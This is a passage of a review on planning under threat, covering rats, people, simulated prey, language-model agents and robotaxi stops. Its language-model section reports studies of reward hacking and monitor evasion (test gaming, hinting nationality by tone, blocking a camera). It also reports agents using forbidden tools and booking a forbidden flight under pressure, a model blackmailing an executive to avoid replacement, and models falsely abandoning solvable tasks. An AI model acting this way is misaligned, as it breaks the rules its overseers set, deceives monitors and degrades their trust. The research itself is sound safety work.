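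*Hippocampal representations differentiate reactive and anticipatory responses during foraging under threat* (Damphousse, Calvin and Redish, 2026) compared fast and anticipatory defences in the same animals. Fourteen rats ran past a robot predator to reach food. After 15 safe laps, the robot lunged on about one in five outward runs for six of the rats and about one in 25 for the other eight.

After an attack, rats often retreated to the nest at once, running faster than on an ordinary return. At other times, they paused on the way out and then turned back without being attacked, moving more slowly than usual. The researchers recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region that represents places, and estimated which part of the track it represented at each moment. During a retreat, the represented location stayed near the site of the attack even as the rat ran away. During a pause that ended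 in turning back, activity favoured the zone where attacks happened, and this bias was already present when the rat set out. Before a rat continued to the food, activity favoured places further along its route.

Different processes can send a rat back to its nest, so an observer who sees only where it went cannot tell whether it was anticipating anything. The recordings of hippocampal activity do not measure how many steps ahead the rat was planning, and they cannot establish that this activity caused its decision.

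Animals also need a way to stop defending themselves. *Fleeing is believing* (Khurana, Mussetto and colleagues, 2026) models mice that have lost a fight with an aggressive mouse. In the model, a mouse approaches the other animal to identify it and flees once its belief that the animal is a threat crosses a threshold. That belief fades as the mouse runs away, but a slower "danger" state keeps it running until it reaches shelter. The danger state serves the same purpose as hysteresis in a robot's trigger. The model matched the mice's overall behaviour well, but a simple random-movement model fitted one type of mouse slightly better, so the danger state remains a hypothesis.

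### Pruning a decision tree after a loss

Planning several moves ahead means searching a decision tree, in which every choice branches into further choices. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) found that people tend to stop searching a branch when they reach a large loss.

The 46 volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen, and each move won or lost a known amount. Gains were 20 or 140 pence. Losses were either 20 pence or a larger amount, which was 70, 100 or 140 pence depending on which of three groups the volunteer was in. In each round, volunteers had between two and eight moves to earn as much as they could. Eight moves allow 256 sequences, far too many for most people to check.

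Huys and colleagues fitted several models to the volunteers' choices. The first, in which a simulated volunteer searches every sequence to the end, predicted 77% of them. In the second, the search has a constant chance of stopping after each move, which has the same effect as a discount factor. The third includes a separate chance of stopping just after a large loss. The best model added to the third an attraction to boxes that had paid well in the past, and it predicted 91% of choices.

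An invented example shows what the extra chance does. Suppose that one route loses 70 pence and then gains 140, while another gains 20 twice. Someone with a 20% chance of breaking off after any move values the routes at

−70 + 0.8 × 140 = 42

20 + 0.8 × 20 = 36

and takes the first, which is indeed better. If the chance of breaking off rises to 50% after the large loss, the first route appears to be worth 0, and the person takes the second.

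Forty of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop planning further along a route, or "prune" it, after a large loss than after other moves. In the 140-pence group, pruning cost them nothing because there was always an equally good route without the large loss. In the other two groups, the best route sometimes included the large loss, so pruning cost money, most of all in the 70-pence group. Volunteers in these two groups still pruned as much as those in the 140-pence group. Volunteers also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as gains, but this did not explain the pruning.

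The effect depended on how much planning the problem required. In a three-move problem, volunteers accepted a 70-pence loss to reach the gain that followed. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, the volunteers tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain.

Pruning is the closest human equivalent of a planning horizon that shrinks in response to something bad, and it suggests how such a design could fail. Many good emergency manoeuvres start with a loss. For example, a delivery robot may have to abandon its parcel or drive hard into a kerb to get out of a car's path. If its planner stops evaluating a plan at the first large loss, it will reject the manoeuvre before evaluating the later steps, in which the car misses the robot. However, volunteers in the experiment were responding to a loss they foresaw within a plan, and an external alarm might affect people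 differently.

### Simulated prey that plan more or less

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) provides the closest evidence on when a reflex is enough and when an animal needs foresight. Mugan and MacIver simulated a prey animal crossing a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. A predator, on average 1.5 times as fast, chased it 75% of the time and moved at random otherwise.

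Before each move, the prey simulated possible futures using an accurate model of the predator. The researchers let it simulate 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 states. Even with 5,000, it could search only about six moves ahead, while safety was at least 14 moves away. Beyond the searched part of the tree, it simulated random moves to the end of the chase, which gave it a crude terminal value.

For comparison, a "habit" prey picked a complete route that had worked before and followed it whatever the predator did. These routes came from the 5,000-state planner.

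The first test took place in open water, where the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. Planning helped more when the prey could see further, with clear increases from one cell to two and from four to five. But habit did about as well as the deepest planning at every visual range, because the successful routes were simple and mostly followed the edges of the grid.

In the second test, set on land, the prey could see the whole grid except the areas behind obstacles. Mugan and MacIver generated 200 landscapes and measured clutter by entropy, which here depends only on the share of blocked cells.

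| Clutter (entropy) | Blocked cells, approximately | Successful routes | Deepest planning compared with habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–0.3) | 0–5% | Much alike | No clear difference in survival |
| Medium (0.4–0.6) | 8–15% | Varied | Planning clearly better |
| High (0.7–0.9) | 19–32% | Much alike | No clear difference in survival |

In landscapes with medium clutter, open areas lay next to hiding places, and the best move depended on where the predator was. Planning prey hid behind obstacles and lured the predator out of the way, while habit prey kept to their route even when it led towards the predator. But when the researchers limited the planning prey's sight to between one and five cells in these landscapes, they did no better than habit prey that could see far.

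This pattern suggests that a prepared reaction might be enough for a delivery robot on an empty street or in a narrow passage, where there are few sensible ways to escape. The robot would need to plan more on a street with scattered parked cars and a driver who reacts to it. If fog or a broken camera set off the alarm, extra planning might help little. The simulation supports these guesses only loosely, because cars do not pursue robots as prey and no robot has a perfect model of a driver.

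Mugan and MacIver also tested a prey that switched between the two methods. It used habit in poorly connected areas and planned when entering or crossing areas with many ways in and out. In complex landscapes, its survival rate was not significantly different from that of prey that always planned. The switch depended on how many options the prey had, not on how close the predator was. An alarm that shortens the horizon whenever danger is near would often reduce planning in the places where this prey planned, because a prey crossing open ground is exposed and also has many options.

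The prey that relied on habit are poor evidence for a short planning horizon, though, because their stored routes ran all the way to safety. They resemble a robot with a good escape plan prepared in advance more than one that replans everything while looking only a second ahead.

### Finding a way around an obstacle

People also navigate less efficiently when something is hunting them. In *Threat impairs flexible use of a cognitive map*, Silston, Ochsner and Aly (2023) had volunteers collect objects in a virtual maze of 13 by 13 tiles, once with a roaming predator and once without. Volunteers received an electric shock when the predator caught them, about 16 or 17 times per person. After three rounds of learning the maze, they sometimes found the path blocked just before they reached an object and had to choose between a shorter and a longer detour.

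The table shows average path lengths in tiles.

| Comparison with the predator maze | Volunteers | Ordinary paths, safe / threat | Detours, safe / threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with money rewards | 31 | 29.9 / 38.7 | 12.1 / 13.4 |
| Maze with no rewards | 30 | 27.8 / 38.5 | 12.0 / 14.4 |
| Maze with rewards and a harmless hiker | 32 | 28.3 / 35.5 | 12.0 / 15.4 |

Detours were 10% to 28% longer under threat. The hiker moved exactly as the predator did and also delayed people when they met, so the presence of another moving figure does not explain the longer detours.

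People may have taken longer paths simply to keep away from the predator. Silston and colleagues argue against this because the difference in detours remained after they adjusted for each person's ordinary path lengths. But ordinary path lengths hardly predicted detour lengths in two of the three experiments, so the adjustment could not have removed much. Some volunteers may have taken the longer detour because the predator was near the shorter one, which would be good planning. The researchers also accept that the predator may have divided people's attention differently during detours.

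In two of the experiments, practice in the safe maze seemed to help people on ordinary paths in the predator maze, even though its layout was different. Threat does not always make navigation worse. *Spatial navigation under threat* (2023) reports that threat improved route retracing in more anxious people compared with less anxious ones. Retracing a known route requires less replanning than finding a detour, which may partly explain the contrast with the predator-maze results.

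### Differences between animals and machines

Freezing helps a rat because predators notice movement, and movement can provoke an attack. Freezing in front of a car gives a robot no such protection. Mobbs and colleagues suggest that fixed defences may cause problems, such as stress, even for people, because modern surroundings differ from those in which the defences evolved. Designers have even less reason to copy such a defence into a machine without checking that it suits the dangers the machine faces.

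The threats in these experiments on people were also mild. Huys and colleagues' volunteers risked losing pence, and Silston and colleagues adjusted the shocks to a level each person could tolerate. In Han, Dong and colleagues (2026), *Vasopressin and angiotensin II pathways differentially modulate human fear response dynamics*, the threats were photographs of snakes and spiders that grew larger on a screen. People might plan much less, or quite differently, if they believed they were about to die.

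Han and colleagues cite earlier findings that people underestimate the time until a threatening object reaches them by 20% to 30%, so a snake four seconds away seems about three seconds away. This error acts like a more sensitive trigger. It makes people react sooner but does not reduce the number of steps they consider.

Narrowed attention also differs from a shorter horizon. Someone who watches a predator closely may forget the layout of the maze but still plan many moves ahead against the predator. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, Wise, Charpentier and colleagues (2023) studied 510 participants in a predator-prey game and found that people's choices best fit a planner that simulated how the threatening agent would pursue its own goals. To imitate this, a designer would keep the horizon long and remove irrelevant details from the robot's model.

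Finally, the simulated prey had only its own life to protect, and none of these studies counted harm to bystanders. A delivery robot that rushes to the kerb to escape danger may knock over a pedestrian.

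## Experiments with language-model agents: short-horizon training and behaviour under pressure

A language-model agent is a program in which a model trained on text chooses actions, such as running code or sending an email, and reads each result before choosing the next. Some researchers have trained such models with a fixed short horizon to see which bad behaviour disappears. Others have put a capable model under a deadline or a threat without changing its training or setting a horizon. Neither kind of experiment tests the effect of shortening the horizon when the agent detects danger.

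### Training one step at a time

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. A model can do this in one step by copying the expected test answers into its code, or in two steps by writing weak tests and then writing code to pass them. In the two-step case, neither step would earn the full reward alone. *MONA*, from a team at Google DeepMind, targets multi-step reward hacking.

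Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows it, so the weak tests get credit for the code that later passes them. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action only with

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the reward for that step and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. Training then makes actions with a high sum more likely, and no later reward flows back to them. This amounts to learning at γ = 0, with the overseer's judgement in place of a terminal value. The model can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer recognises each step as useful.

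The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, on two tasks of two steps each. In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests from a plain-language description and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that trivial code could pass. It earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Both methods used the same rewards, and the model sometimes tried weak tests under both, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

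In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the right answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model got past the monitor by conveying nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with doubt, and its decisions followed the tone. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA-trained model's score didn't change and was close to the best score possible without knowing nationality.

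The researchers varied the agent's horizon in a grid-world task. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera's view, it can push in both. Each box earns a reward of 1 and each step subtracts 0.01, so the second box is worth a detour of almost 100 steps. An agent with a one-step horizon and a perfect overseer pushed in one box and stopped. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. There was no such range of horizons for the delivery robot's choices about the charging bay and the flower bed.

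### Where the protection ends

The overseer's approval must not depend on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a frozen model made the final decision, and the result served as the approval for the summary. The model in training learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the frozen model detected the hint. The hacking returned even though the training was still myopic.

MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. The researchers gave the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. They therefore advised against using MONA on the models of early 2025, whose reward hacking people could usually still detect and correct. They presented it as preparation for models whose strategies people can't evaluate.

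A good overseer is also hard to build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the camera task. In data released from the original experiment, a neural-network agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA, where it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one trained from examples. The best run again had no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This agent was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely completes anything has little chance to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

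Developers have other reasons to reward individual steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, explains that a single reward at the end of a long task gives little information about any one step, so step-level supervision has become a central problem in training agents. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on one segment of a text at a time and improved their long-form writing. But step rewards alone don't give MONA's protection. The ordinary training in the *MONA* experiments also rewarded every step, and the models hacked their rewards because earlier actions still got credit for later rewards.

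MONA makes the model's training myopic, but not its thinking (see the section on power-seeking for this distinction). The model keeps the foresight it learned from text, and a single response can contain a whole plan. The researchers accept that a model might still carry out a multi-step hack for reasons unrelated to this training. They also say that each step must be small enough that the agent cannot do unacceptable damage in a single step.

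MONA does not change its planning horizon in response to an alarm, so it is closer to Holtman's permanently short-sighted agent than to a robot that shortens its plan when a sensor detects danger.

### Deadlines, shortages and threatened replacement

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models break an explicit rule under pressure. It gave twelve models simulated jobs in four high-risk fields, including cybersecurity and biosecurity. Each task came with an approved tool and a forbidden one, and the instructions described the harm the forbidden tool would do. The approved tool always returned an error, and the model was told that the error was not its fault. The model then received up to twelve messages that applied increasing pressure of one kind, such as a deadline, a shortage of computing resources, financial losses or its own replacement.

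The table gives the share of tasks in which a model used the forbidden tool at least once.

| Model | Before any pressure | Over the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% |

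These columns overstate the effect of pressure, because the first covers one round and the second covers thirteen. If GPT-4o had the same 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool in every round, regardless of pressure, it would use the tool at least once in 46.5% of tasks (1 − 0.953¹³), which is almost exactly the measured figure. GPT-4o's failures did build up at a fairly steady rate. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39%, half of what Sehwag and colleagues measured, so something in the later rounds made that model more likely to use the tool. The calculation treats rounds as independent, which they aren't, because some tasks lead to forbidden tool use more often than others. It therefore shows only how much the extra rounds could matter.

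Sehwag and colleagues also report that for some models, more than 90% of the forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages had an effect. But the next message also arrived whenever a model gave up on the task, so it repeated the request as well as making a threat. A control group that received the same number of neutral reminders would have separated these two effects.

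When the researchers asked directly, the models correctly identified the forbidden tool as not allowed in more than 99% of cases, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the failures. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name while keeping the same warnings raised o4-mini's failure rate from 15.8% to 59.3%. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

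### Goals that conflict with the rules

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, measured the average share of rules an agent obeys per step, a score that extra rounds do not inflate. In one of their scenarios, a user urgently needs to reach Tokyo by 9:00, the rules forbid air travel, and the fastest train arrives five hours late. The agent searched the rail routes, retried, confirmed that none would work, and then booked a flight as an "exception". Without the urgent wording, the agent politely refused when it found no workable route.

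Under high pressure, GPT-4o's rule score fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while the share of goals it achieved rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Jiang and Tang interpret this as a strategic sacrifice of safety for results. This fits GPT-4o better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rule score fell from 0.692 to 0.468 while its success rate also fell, from 0.663 to 0.585. Only two of the five models achieved more goals under pressure. Some of the decline in rule scores may be due to poorer work in a harder situation. In an earlier test without deliberate pressure, unreliable tools and tasks of more than fifty steps led agents to break more rules.

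Asking GPT-4o to review its own plan for violations did not help. Its score under pressure was 0.529 with the review and 0.545 without it. Jiang and Tang also tried hiding the urgent messages and tool failures from the part of the agent that plans. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.468 to 0.558, but GPT-4o's only from 0.545 to 0.561. They conclude that the violations come from perceiving the pressure, not from the difficulty of the task. For GPT-4o, however, nearly nine-tenths of the original drop in score remained after the pressure was hidden from the planner.

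### Running out of room

A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. Developers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, which are short pieces of words. An agent whose window is nearly full may be unable to finish its task, much like a robot with a low battery.

Some models abandon a long task even when it fits within their limits. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The largest version takes 4,095 moves, but every puzzle fitted within the models' limits. The share of failures in which the model abandoned the puzzle and wrote that it was too long was 73.4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66.3% for DeepSeek R1, 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

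Models overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24% in attempts with such claims and underestimated them by 19% in other attempts. The researchers asked for these estimates after each attempt, so the wrong estimates may not have caused the models to stop. Fine-tuning on successful solutions without such claims cut the behaviour by more than half, which suggests that training can reduce the false alarms that lead a model to stop early. However, when a model made such a claim and still solved the puzzle, it used 54% more tokens, whereas a shortened plan would be expected to use fewer.

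In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) had newer models answer questions about US government finances by searching a large set of documents. The models ran in NVIDIA's agent software, NOOA, which explicitly warned a model when its context window was nearly full. The model could then replace part of its history with a summary.

After the first warning, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly answered and ended the task, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly wrote a summary and continued. GPT-6.1 Sol read the instructions for the summary tool first in 69% of cases, and Kimi K3 summarised immediately in 49%. Continuing helped GPT-6.1 Sol. With a small context window of 32,000 tokens, it answered 56% of the questions correctly when it managed its own history, compared with 21% when the software summarised automatically. Opus 5.5 did worse managing its own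 history than with automatic summaries when the window was small.

The threshold depended on a single instruction, in which the researchers told the models to consider summarising only once the window was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically wrote its first summary when a 128,000-token window was 29% full, instead of 84%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored about 8 points below the automatic method without it, in windows of this size or larger. An agent that responds too early to a warning can lose information it still needs.

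Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing an alarm that narrows an agent's plan. But it measured accuracy and cost, not safety, and a summary may not shorten the plan. None of the experiments gave an agent an alarm that shortened its planning horizon and then measured the harm that followed.

### Emotion-like patterns inside a model

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly instead of changing its situation. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion, without claiming that the model feels anything. The "desperate" pattern became active when the model registered, deep into a coding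 session, that it was running low on tokens.

In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered a secret about the executive responsible. It tried to blackmail the executive in 22% of runs, though the released version rarely does. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised this rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. The two patterns had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that had no legitimate solution. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a similar effect on blackmail in Gemma 3 12B, a small open model.

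The programming result looks like short-sightedness, because cheating passes the tests at once and the useless code causes trouble later. The blackmail result is harder to explain that way, because the benefits of avoiding replacement come afterwards, and an agent that cared less about the future should have less reason to seek them. However, the replacement was only minutes away, close enough to matter even to a fairly short-sighted agent.

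At moderate strength, the "anger" pattern increased blackmail, but at high strength the model revealed the secret to the whole company and so lost its leverage. This could be a failure to think one step ahead, or a change of goal from self-protection to retaliation.

### Shorter planning or different priorities

The same difficulty affects all the pressure experiments, because a harmful shortcut can come from ignoring later consequences or from caring less about them. In Sehwag and colleagues' tasks, the instructions spelled out the harm, so the models needed little foresight to know about it. The travel agent made several searches before it broke the rule. Both cases look more like a change of priorities than a failure to look ahead, but neither experiment varied how far away the consequences were.

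An experiment could do that by giving a software agent two separate choices. It can skip a backup, which gains 1 now but causes a harm of 3 later. It can also give up 1 now to organise its files and gain 3 ten steps later. The table shows how much each later event counts for three agents. An agent should avoid the harm, or make the investment, if the figure for that event is above 1.

| Agent | Harm 1 step later | Harm 10 steps later | Benefit 10 steps later |
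|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (γ = 0.99) | 2.97 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Shorter horizon (γ = 0.5) | 1.50 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Harm counts for a quarter (γ = 0.99) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 2.71 |

The agent with the shorter horizon still makes the backup if the harm is one step away, but it stops organising its files. The agent with different priorities skips the backup in both cases and keeps organising its files. The last column is especially useful because it involves no harm and no rule. If pressure makes an agent stop doing harmless work that only helps later, its planning horizon has probably shortened.

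Experiments need to measure the agent's behaviour without pressure first. *Why Reasoning Fails To Plan* (2026) argues that step-by-step reasoning already makes language-model agents act greedily in long tasks, and an agent that plans only two steps ahead without pressure has little horizon left to shorten. Reading the agent's written reasoning can't reliably replace this test, because when Anthropic strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model sometimes cheated more while its reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

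### Pausing, asking and keeping actions reversible

Stopping is usually safer for a software agent than for a robot in a street, and many coding agents ask a person to approve a command before running it. But a pause prevents harm only while the agent stays paused. In *PropensityBench*, a model could declare a task impossible and stop, and GPT-4o did so in 52.1% of rounds. It still used the forbidden tool in 46.1% of tasks, because the next message started it again. An exit rule requires disinterested outsiders to control restarts, but in those tasks the simulated managers who could restart the agent were also pressing it for results.

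Some software makes an agent's actions easier to undo. NOOA, for example, archives the original text when a model summarises its history. GPT-6.1 Sol went back to archived text after about 19% of its summaries, so the archive was useful in practice. Keeping the original also works for edited files and deleted records, but it can't reverse a payment or a sent email. After an alarm, an agent limited to reversible actions could keep reading files and drafting changes while it waited for a person to approve the rest. This limit resembles a recovery condition for a robot, because the agent can always return to an earlier state.

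A separate checker can also inspect each plan before the agent carries it out, but Jiang and Tang found that this gave only a 3.2% improvement in preliminary tests. If urgent messages make a model break more rules, as their results suggest, an alarm sent to the model as an urgent message might do the same. A designer could instead send the alarm to the surrounding software, which can withdraw the model's access to risky tools without telling it to hurry.

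The alarm could also be based on the model's internal activity. Anthropic suggests monitoring patterns such as "desperate" while a model is in use, and checking its output more closely when they spike. This could catch problems that don't show in the written reasoning. A useful trigger would need a threshold with tolerable rates of false and missed alarms, which the steering experiments do not provide. The pattern also becomes active when a model reads about someone else's desperation, so an agent that answers emails from distressed customers could trigger frequent false alarms.

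## Records of robotaxi fleets: what happens when the fallback is to stop

A robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, usually stops when it meets a situation it cannot handle. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs robotaxis in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Unlike the robots in the earlier trials, its cars stop among other people's cars, buses and ambulances, so a stop can protect the passengers and still harm someone a few streets away. A single event can also stop hundreds of cars at once.

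### What a minimal risk condition is

Engineers take most of their terms for automated driving from the standard SAE J3016. It defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*).

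The name "minimal risk condition" is misleading, because the definition only requires that the stop be meant to reduce risk and sets no limit on the risk that remains. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Smith, who has pushed for four years to add such a limit, reports with regret that the term may soon become "mitigated risk condition". Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe the condition as the least risky state available at the time, which may still be riskier than anyone would accept. The definition also covers only the risk of a crash, so a parked robotaxi that blocks an ambulance can still meet it.

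Usually, the car slows, pulls over to the kerb, stops and turns on its hazard lights. It then contacts remote staff, who give it information or advice. The car still drives itself, unlike in remote driving, where a person steers and brakes from a distance.

This sequence mixes two of the four designs from the first section. A car that halts in its lane uses the stopping design, while a car that looks for a free stretch of kerb has switched to a separate safety goal and must plan far enough ahead to reach it. Neither car continues its trip with a shorter planning horizon, so fleet records are only indirect evidence about that design. But if designers treat the problem as solved once the car stops, a stopping rule can, like a short horizon, leave out what happens around the car over the next ten minutes.

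### In the lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway

Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre counts as risk-minimising only if the system first examines its surroundings. Simply braking in a straight line doesn't qualify, even if it ends well. In earlier simulations by several of the same researchers, a remotely driven car lost its connection on a city street and braked with another car behind it. They judged this fallback unsafe because, even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would, the one behind was likely to hit it.

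SAE J3016 and ISO 23793-1 classify in-lane stops differently. The SAE standard gives stopping in the lane as an example of "failure mitigation", which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition. The ISO standard treats an in-lane stop as one kind of minimal risk manoeuvre.

Speed makes a large difference to the danger. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 135 m to stop from 108 km/h, but only about 40 m from 50 km/h. Kröger and Brettin compare the stopping places as follows:

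| Where the car stands | Motorway | City or country road |
|---|---|---|
| In a traffic lane | Usually not considered safe; resume the trip or reach the shoulder if possible | Less critical, but the car should still move aside |
| On the shoulder | Usually the least risky place; rejoining fast traffic may be worse than staying | Usually leaves time to arrange a repair or a driver |

They discuss privately owned cars, and their ranking is based on considered judgement rather than measured risks. They list nearly 30 reasons for a car to stop, from flash ice to a passenger grabbing the controls. They worked through what might happen next in five of these cases, in brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants.

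Most rules and research cover only what happens until the car stops, but somebody has to decide what it does next. Under European Union rules, a fully automated car may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. If the cause remains, a remote operator can leave the car where it is or have it "limp" to a better place, such as the next motorway exit. If the car moves, the connection may fail halfway, or the faulty car may swerve into a faster lane. Drivers who expect it to stay still may misjudge its movement. Kröger and Brettin conclude that both leaving the car and moving it may be unacceptable.

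Both papers therefore suggest restricting where the car drives. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches roadworks it wasn't designed for and calls a remote operator, but the connection drops while the car is among the workers. The operator can no longer steer the car, and its own system wasn't designed to stop safely there. Brettin and colleagues would allow remote operation only where the car can still stop properly without the connection. As with a recovery set, this means the car must refuse some trips it could probably complete.

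### Eleven incidents on the public record

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 publicly documented incidents from news reports, city documents, a legal filing and a 2024 California State Assembly hearing, which supplied five of them. The paper sorts the incidents by which part of the driving system fell short: perception (detecting what is around the car), planning (choosing a path) or control (following that path). Seven of the 11 incidents fall into two categories, so the categories do not separate causes cleanly.

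In 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until responders moved the car. Tandon and colleagues attribute the incident to perception and planning. The stop may have been a success under the definition in SAE J3016, because the car hit nobody.

During a storm, also in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over as intended, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp, and police had to move them. Tandon and colleagues class this as a planning failure, and it shows that how well a separate safety goal works depends on which places are listed as safe. In San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the traffic lanes of narrow streets and could not clear the road, which the review attributes to control.

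The records also include incidents other than stops. At the California hearing, officials described robotaxis that drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. Other entries involve a delivery robot that blocked a fire engine and the October 2023 crash in San Francisco, which the next section examines.

Tandon and colleagues meant their collection to be a representative sample of the problems robotaxis have with people around them. Because they looked for problems, it can't show how often a stop goes wrong. But it includes repeated complaints, across cities and companies, that people on the scene could not get a stopped car to move. Tandon and colleagues recommend teaching cars to follow gestures and spoken instructions. In controlled tests, one system recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. If a car could follow a police officer's instructions,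 the officer could end the stop without waiting for remote staff, provided that the car could also tell an officer from a prankster.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. KTVU reported in *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* that 130,000 customers lost power.

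Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed, and it waits for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) describes how this worked during the blackout:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | First dark signals; cars cross them without notable trouble for several hours |
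| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides and steps up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads immediately.

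Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people retrieved the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, similarly reports at least 63 retrievals. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis probably refers to stops, because it is nearly twice the number of cars in the area.

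The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that same day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, that would be fewer than one long stop for every four crossings, and some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

A few of the stops that evening did serious harm. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. A count of stops doesn't show this harm, which depended on where each car stood and who needed to pass.

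Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the dark traffic signals. That is plausible, since human drivers also had to cope with the dark signals, but nobody has separated the signals' effect from that of the stopped robotaxis.

### Why the cars waited

In the first days, some experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to remote staff. Smith considered that explanation, but also that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that the company might have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests when there were more than its staff could answer. Waymo's later account of a backlog supports the last explanation. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

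A simple model shows how suddenly such a backlog can appear. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, and each request takes one minute, so the team can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request per 80 minutes of driving, so the fleet sends about 10 a minute and hardly any car waits.

Now suppose that dark signals make each car request help once per 10 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 80 requests a minute. The team still answers only 20 a minute, so cars accumulate in the queue until just 200 are moving. The other 600 are stopped in the street, each for about 30 minutes. The change is abrupt. The team can just about cope with one request per 40 minutes of driving, but at one per 20 minutes, half the fleet is stopped.

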